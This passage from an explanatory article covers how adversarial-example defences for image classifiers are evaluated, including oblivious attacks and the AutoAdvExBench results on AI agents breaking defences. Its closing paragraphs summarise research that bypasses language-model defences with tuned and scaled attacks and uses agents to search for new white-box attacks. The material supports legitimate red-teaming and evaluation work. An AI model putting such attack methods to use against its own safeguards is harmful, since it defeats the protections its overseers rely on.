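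The network shows no obvious sign of gradient masking either. Its blocks are differentiable, so PGD could compute gradients through them directly. The network kept 46.4% accuracy against adversarial images built on other models at twice the normal limit. The white-box attack reduced accuracy further even at the normal limit, as expected when the gradients are useful.

The 42.6% nevertheless overstates the network's robustness. Xie and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of attack, PGD with random targets, and an untargeted attack is a harder test. The best ResNet-50 on the leaderboard in the previous section keeps only 35% accuracy under AutoAttack, at a limit of just 4/255. ResNet-152 is larger, but it is unlikely to be more robust at four times that limit, so most of the difference probably comes from the easier test.

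Independent tests of feature denoising seem scarce. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tests three such networks with white-box access. It replaces the sign function in six existing attacks with a version that changes colour values more when their gradients are larger. This raised success rates by 4.0 to 9.8 percentage points. Standard sign steps therefore miss some adversarial images on these networks, but 2,000 steps of PGD might still find them, so the result doesn't give a better estimate of the networks' robust accuracy.

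### When the attacker doesn't know about the defence

Some defences hold only because the test assumes a less informed attacker. The winner of the defence track at NIPS 2017 was a denoiser that cleans the image before classification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which presents this defence, reports results for "white-box" attacks but acknowledges in a footnote that these should be called oblivious attacks. The attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know that a denoiser processed the image first.

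An oblivious attack is a legitimate way to test, for example, whether a new filter would stop attack images already in circulation. It provides little evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who learns of it.

Xie and colleagues later tested the same denoiser against the five best attacks from the 2017 contest, counting an image as correct only if the classifier labelled all five attacked versions correctly. The denoiser scored 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two most damaging attacks. The test was harsh because it let each pixel value change by up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, twice the contest's maximum. But an adversarially trained ResNet-152 without denoising scored 43.1% on the same test, although it too had been trained with a limit of only 16.

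The next contest, CAAD 2018, adopted this all-or-nothing rule, and a network with feature denoising won it with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attacks. The runner-up had 40.8%, and everyone else scored less than 10%. Even under this rule, the contest result did not reliably indicate white-box robustness. The winning network had 56.0% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, slightly more than the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks, but after 100 steps it had 40.4%, five points less than the ResNet-152.

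Kannan and colleagues also used a narrow threat model, restricted to targeted attacks. This is reasonable where only a particular wrong label matters, as with the face-recognition door at the start, but the model that Engstrom and colleagues attacked failed even against targeted attacks, which are easier to defend against.

### Can AI agents do the re-evaluation?

Outside researchers have broken many defences since 2018. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Adaptive attacks by a defence's own developers are not enough to show that it works. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried to adapt their attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) applies this precedent to defences for AI agents.

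Each of these re-evaluations took expert work, and there are far more defences than experts willing to attack them. AutoAdvExBench measures whether an AI agent, a language model that can run code and act on the results, could do this work instead. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and picked out 211 distinct image defences with public code. They could get only 46 running, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Some papers had several implementations, so there were 51 implementations in total. They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, in which experts had rewritten real defences in short, clear code.

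The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, which is 8/255 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It may run any program. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the agent's altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The attacks are untargeted, so any misclassification counts as an error.

The agent works through four tasks, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the first tests, show where it got stuck on the 51 real implementations:

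1. Run the defence on an image and get probabilities out. It managed this for 31.
2. Make the computation differentiable. It managed this for 22.
3. Take one gradient step that increases errors. It managed this for 13.
4. Extend this to a full PGD attack. It managed this for 11.

The second task often requires BPDA, and the agent sometimes chose a useless approximation for the backward pass. It once wrote a backward pass that returned the sum of the input pixels. PyTorch accepts such a gradient, but it doesn't indicate which pixels to change. When a defence had obfuscated gradients and PGD stalled, the agent never correctly identified a fix.

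No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Anyone re-testing a defence from the years when CleverHans ran on TensorFlow 1 would face the same difficulty.

The first results appeared in March 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher ones in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* in July:

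| Agent | Exercises broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real implementations. Finding the relevant part of a large, untidy program and getting it to run evidently matters at least as much as knowing how to attack a defence.

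Even a strong attack may not be able to break all the real defences in the collection, because some use adversarial training, and a well-trained network may keep more than half its accuracy under any attack. The best ImageNet classifier on the leaderboard keeps about three quarters of its accuracy at 4/255. Breaking a defence in the benchmark also doesn't prove that the published version is broken, since Carlini and colleagues simplified some of the defences or may have chosen poor settings for them.

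These scores also come from models that are well over a year old. Agents have become far better at long programming tasks since then, so current ones would probably break considerably more defences. Even in early 2025, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so developers have little reason not to run an agent against their own defence before publishing it, although a failed attack would not prove that the defence is robust.

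Researchers who test language models have reached similar conclusions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) bypassed 12 recent language-model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, by tuning and scaling up several kinds of attack, including human-guided ones. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The paper also notes that skilled people still find attacks on language models that automated methods miss, whereas simple algorithms such as PGD break image defences far more reliably than people could by hand.

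*Claudini* (2026) uses AI agents to invent attack algorithms. The resulting white-box attacks on language models beat more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes that every new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated search. Image defences would suit such a search well, because a program can check each attack by counting the output labels.
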